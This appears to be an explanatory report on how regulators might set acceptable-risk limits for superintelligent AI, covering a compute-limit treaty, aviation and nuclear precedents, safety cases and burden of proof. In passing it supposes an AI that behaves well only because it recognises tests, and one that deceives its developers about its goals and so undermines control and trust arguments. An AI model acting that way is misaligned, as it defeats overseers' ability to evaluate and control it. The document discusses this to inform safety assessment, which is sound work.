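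The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit the computing used for training, which inspectors can estimate from the chips a developer uses and how long it runs them. Scher and colleagues did not derive the limits from an acceptable level of risk. They call the figures guesses and say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. The limits would also weaken over time. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, after five years a developer could do within the limit what would take 243 times the limit today. The treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms too.

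The treaty proposal lists several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, none of them numerical. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the system. The details remain open to debate. The official could examine a record of solved problems, but it would come from systems weaker than the one she was judging.

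### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators do set numerical limits in other industries, but they had records to work from. For example, in their guidance on aircraft design, American and European regulators start from the past rate of serious accidents, about one per million flight hours. They attribute about a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems, which makes one per 10 million hours. They then assume that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so the limit for each is one in a billion flight hours.

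In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. That existing risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a reactor may add up to 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's reactors would have had about two such accidents in their 20,000 reactor-years, and they have had three. The record is short, but it is long enough to rule out a rate ten times the benchmark, which would have produced about 20 accidents.

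In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) suggests using commercial aviation as a starting point for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. He offers this figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity, but does not say whether it applies to each system, each year or all of the future. If it applied to each year, it would allow a risk of up to about one in 100,000 over a century.

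Limits like these can seem strict or lax depending on whether they describe the risk to one person or to the world. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A one in a million risk to one person is no more than the American goal allows a reactor's neighbour over two years. Across the world's population, the same risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, because there is a one in a million chance that everyone dies. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that principle, a limit borrowed from air crashes is too generous for extinction, which is consistent with Price calling it an upper limit.

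### What a limit of one in a million requires

Suppose the official tightens her limit from one in 100,000 to one in a million. Suppose also that the company's system is completely safe if its safety argument is sound, and that if the argument fails she is back to a 10% risk. That is close to what the expert panel said in 2026 about a future with rapid AI progress. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the highest acceptable chance that the argument fails is:

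0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001

The argument is allowed to fail at most once in 100,000 times. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of 10% would raise that limit to about once in 3,800. Published rates of scientific error give little support for either failure rate.

The company might therefore offer five arguments, any one of which would be enough to show that the system is safe. If each is 90% reliable and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, which would meet the limit.

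But suppose there is a 1% chance of a single flaw that defeats all five arguments. For instance, they might all rely on test results, and the system might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. This flaw alone contributes a risk of 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000, which is a thousand times the limit. Each argument in the table still has a 10% chance of failing, and in the last column the common flaw accounts for one percentage point of that.

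| Number of arguments | Risk if they fail independently | Risk with a 1% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 550 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 930 |
| 5 | 1 in a million | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

The second and third arguments are worth having because they reduce the risk about ninefold. Further arguments add almost nothing. To meet the limit, the official would have to be at least 99.999% sure that the arguments had no flaw in common, which is as hard as being that sure of a single argument.

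Finding five arguments that differ enough is also difficult. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety argument. Developers can argue that a system is unable to cause the harm, that they can control it, or that they can trust it not to cause the harm. The first argument is hardly available for superintelligence, and the draft treaty rules it out by defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The company would have to rely on control and trust, and a system that had deceived its developers about its goals could undermine both.

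### How a safety case expresses confidence

AI companies have begun to organise such arguments into safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced them and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and from there to release. A developer can write a safety case without saying how confident it is in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried to add that figure in 2025, using a method called Assurance 2.0 on a safety case about cyberattacks. The main steps are:

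1. State the overall claim, in this case that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rests on two narrower claims, that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.
2. Divide these into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and check that the conclusion follows if they are all true.
3. Estimate the probability that each of the smallest claims is true.
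4. Search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. Developers overlook problems in their own systems, so this step needs outsiders whose job is to find flaws.
5. Combine the probabilities into an overall level of confidence, then decide which of the remaining doubts to tackle first.

Multiplying the probabilities of the claims assumes that they are independent. Adding up the doubts gives an upper limit on the overall doubt whether or not they are. The two methods give almost the same answer in the small part of the case described earlier, where seven claims each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. To reach the 99.999% that the official's limit implies, she could allow each of the seven claims an average doubt of about one in 700,000. A complete safety case would have many more claims, so the average doubt allowed for each would be even smaller.

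The estimates in the third step remained subjective. To make them easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of the experts in a Delphi study. Anyone can repeat the process and read the reasoning the models produce, which is an improvement on relying on one engineer's judgment. But the models may make the same mistake every time, and people still have to decide how to divide up the claim and how much cyber risk is "unacceptable". Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify, though they thought the attempt improved the safety case. They left open whether any practical method could provide the confidence needed when the potential harms are catastrophic.

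They also point out that a developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against its confidence in that claim. It could claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, with only moderate confidence, or that the chance of more than a billion dollars of damage is below 1%, with higher confidence. The official would need to know both the claimed level of risk and the confidence in it, because the developer could make either one look good at the expense of the other.

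Regulators of aircraft software avoid relying on a probability they cannot check by relying instead on a standard for good engineering practice. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI, as Barrett and colleagues note, so developers have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. Regulators could write one, but they would have no history of safe superintelligences to show that following it worked.

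Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lets them express risk as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines likelihood with severity in words or numbers, or a probability distribution. Companies therefore don't have to invent precise figures, but an official with a numerical limit could not apply it to an estimate given in words, because "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

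### Whether a guess can justify a ban

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a political objection to using unchecked estimates. They argue that a government must be able to explain to the public why it is restricting people's freedom, and that it should not do so because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast therefore owes the public a reason, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. The explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would require people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

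They also distrust the cost-benefit calculation that often follows from an estimate. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which seems to justify almost anything, including stopping AI development. If the 1% is a guess, so is the 80 million, though it looks much more like a fact.

A ban could have major drawbacks. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the Sanders and Casar proposal "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical discoveries and lower costs for families. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, given that other industries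 take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Price begins with the harm that being wrong would do, using two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a warning about AI could kill everyone, so Price would ask much more of the people who dismiss it than of those who give it. He does not claim that the warnings are correct. He accepts that the probabilities are imprecise and contested, but thinks people have to work with them because doing nothing is also a choice.

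A critic could object that Price's principle would let anyone stop any project by describing a big enough disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point, but says it does not apply to AI, because some of the field's leading scientists give probabilities that are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that answer because they think the experts have no special knowledge of this question. The two sides disagree about whether a warning from many well-informed people counts as evidence when none of them can justify a number.

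Price disagrees only partly with Narayanan and Kapoor, because they address different questions. Price asks when a danger is too serious to ignore, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask when a government may restrict people because of it. A danger can be serious enough to investigate without being well enough established to justify a ban. Investigating without a ban works for existing AI systems, which researchers can study while people go on using them. It works less well for a superintelligence, because the most informative way to investigate one would be to build it.

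People who agree on how good or bad each outcome would be can still disagree about whether to permit a system, because they estimate the probability of catastrophe differently. Suppose that having superintelligence a year earlier would save 8 million lives, and that only people alive today count. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points (8 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that a year of safety research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at one in a million could not, because the whole risk is then only a thousandth of the required reduction.

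### Ranges and staged permission

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, rather than restrictions on AI development. A reader commenting on their essay added that such policies should also do good if the risk is high. Better protection for power grids against cyberattack would do good in either case. Permission to build a superintelligence might be an excellent decision if the risk is one in a million but a terrible one if it is 10%. An official can use a range of estimates to decide whether to permit a system only if the whole range is above or below the official's limit for acceptable risk.

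An official could divide the decision into stages. The Sanders and Casar bill would do this for the advanced AI it does not ban. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. For superintelligence, the official might allow a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, and require new evidence for each one. Each step would involve less extrapolation than a leap to superintelligence, and she could stop if the evidence became worrying.

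Scher and colleagues warn against waiting for a danger sign before stopping, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. The next system might be the dangerous one, and once somebody had trained it, governments would have to control who could run it as well as who could train others. The official would therefore need to know that each step was small enough, which is another estimate she could not check. Small risks also accumulate: if each of 20 stages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

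She could also set qualitative conditions at each stage. The company might have to predict how its next system would behave in tests designed by outsiders, explain any serious incident with the last one, and show that its operators could shut the system down. A company can visibly fail these conditions, which would give the official reasons for refusal that she could explain to the public. Meeting them all would not show that the risk was below one in a million. People could also disagree about whether a condition had been met, so it matters who decides.

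### Who has to prove the case

Suppose the official has considered all the evidence and thinks the risk could be anywhere between one in a million and 10%, a range that includes her limit. Her decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. She has to grant permission if the law allows her to refuse only when the government has shown that the risk is above the limit, but she has to refuse if the law requires the company to show that the risk is below it.

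Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want restrictions, which is why their essay concentrates on estimates that may be too high. Their principle is harder to apply to the company, which is using a low estimate to get permission for something that might kill people who never agreed to it. Many reasonable people would reject the company's figure of one in a million. If a government may not rely on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, it may not rely on that figure any more than on a campaigner's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that building a computer system takes away nobody's freedom unless there is good reason to think it dangerous. The main dispute would then be over how much reason is enough.

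Under existing law, the burden of proving safety varies by industry. American drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence, but most software goes on sale without approval. Roll Call quotes Casar telling reporters that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He was exaggerating, but his claim is true of most industries in which one failure can kill many people.

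The draft treaty goes further than a licensing rule. Under its definitions, anyone who develops AI beyond the computing limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. Governments would not have to prove intent or danger. Scher and colleagues justify such caution by pointing out that nobody knows how much more progress would produce a superintelligence, so a rule that banned only the final step might come too late.

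Placing the burden of proof on either side can decide the outcome in advance. If the company has to demonstrate a risk below one in a million, and no available method can do that, the limit works as a ban. A government could openly call for a permanent ban, as Sanders and Casar do, but if it wants a conditional one, it has to choose conditions that achievable evidence could meet. Requiring the government to show that the risk is too high has the same problem, because the government may be unable to do so until a catastrophe is under way.

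One reason to put the burden of proof on the company is that the official can correct a mistaken refusal when the company applies again with better evidence, but cannot undo a catastrophe. This reasoning assumes that other developers also wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If a less careful developer would then build the system anyway, a refusal might barely reduce the danger, or even increase it. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to cover every country.
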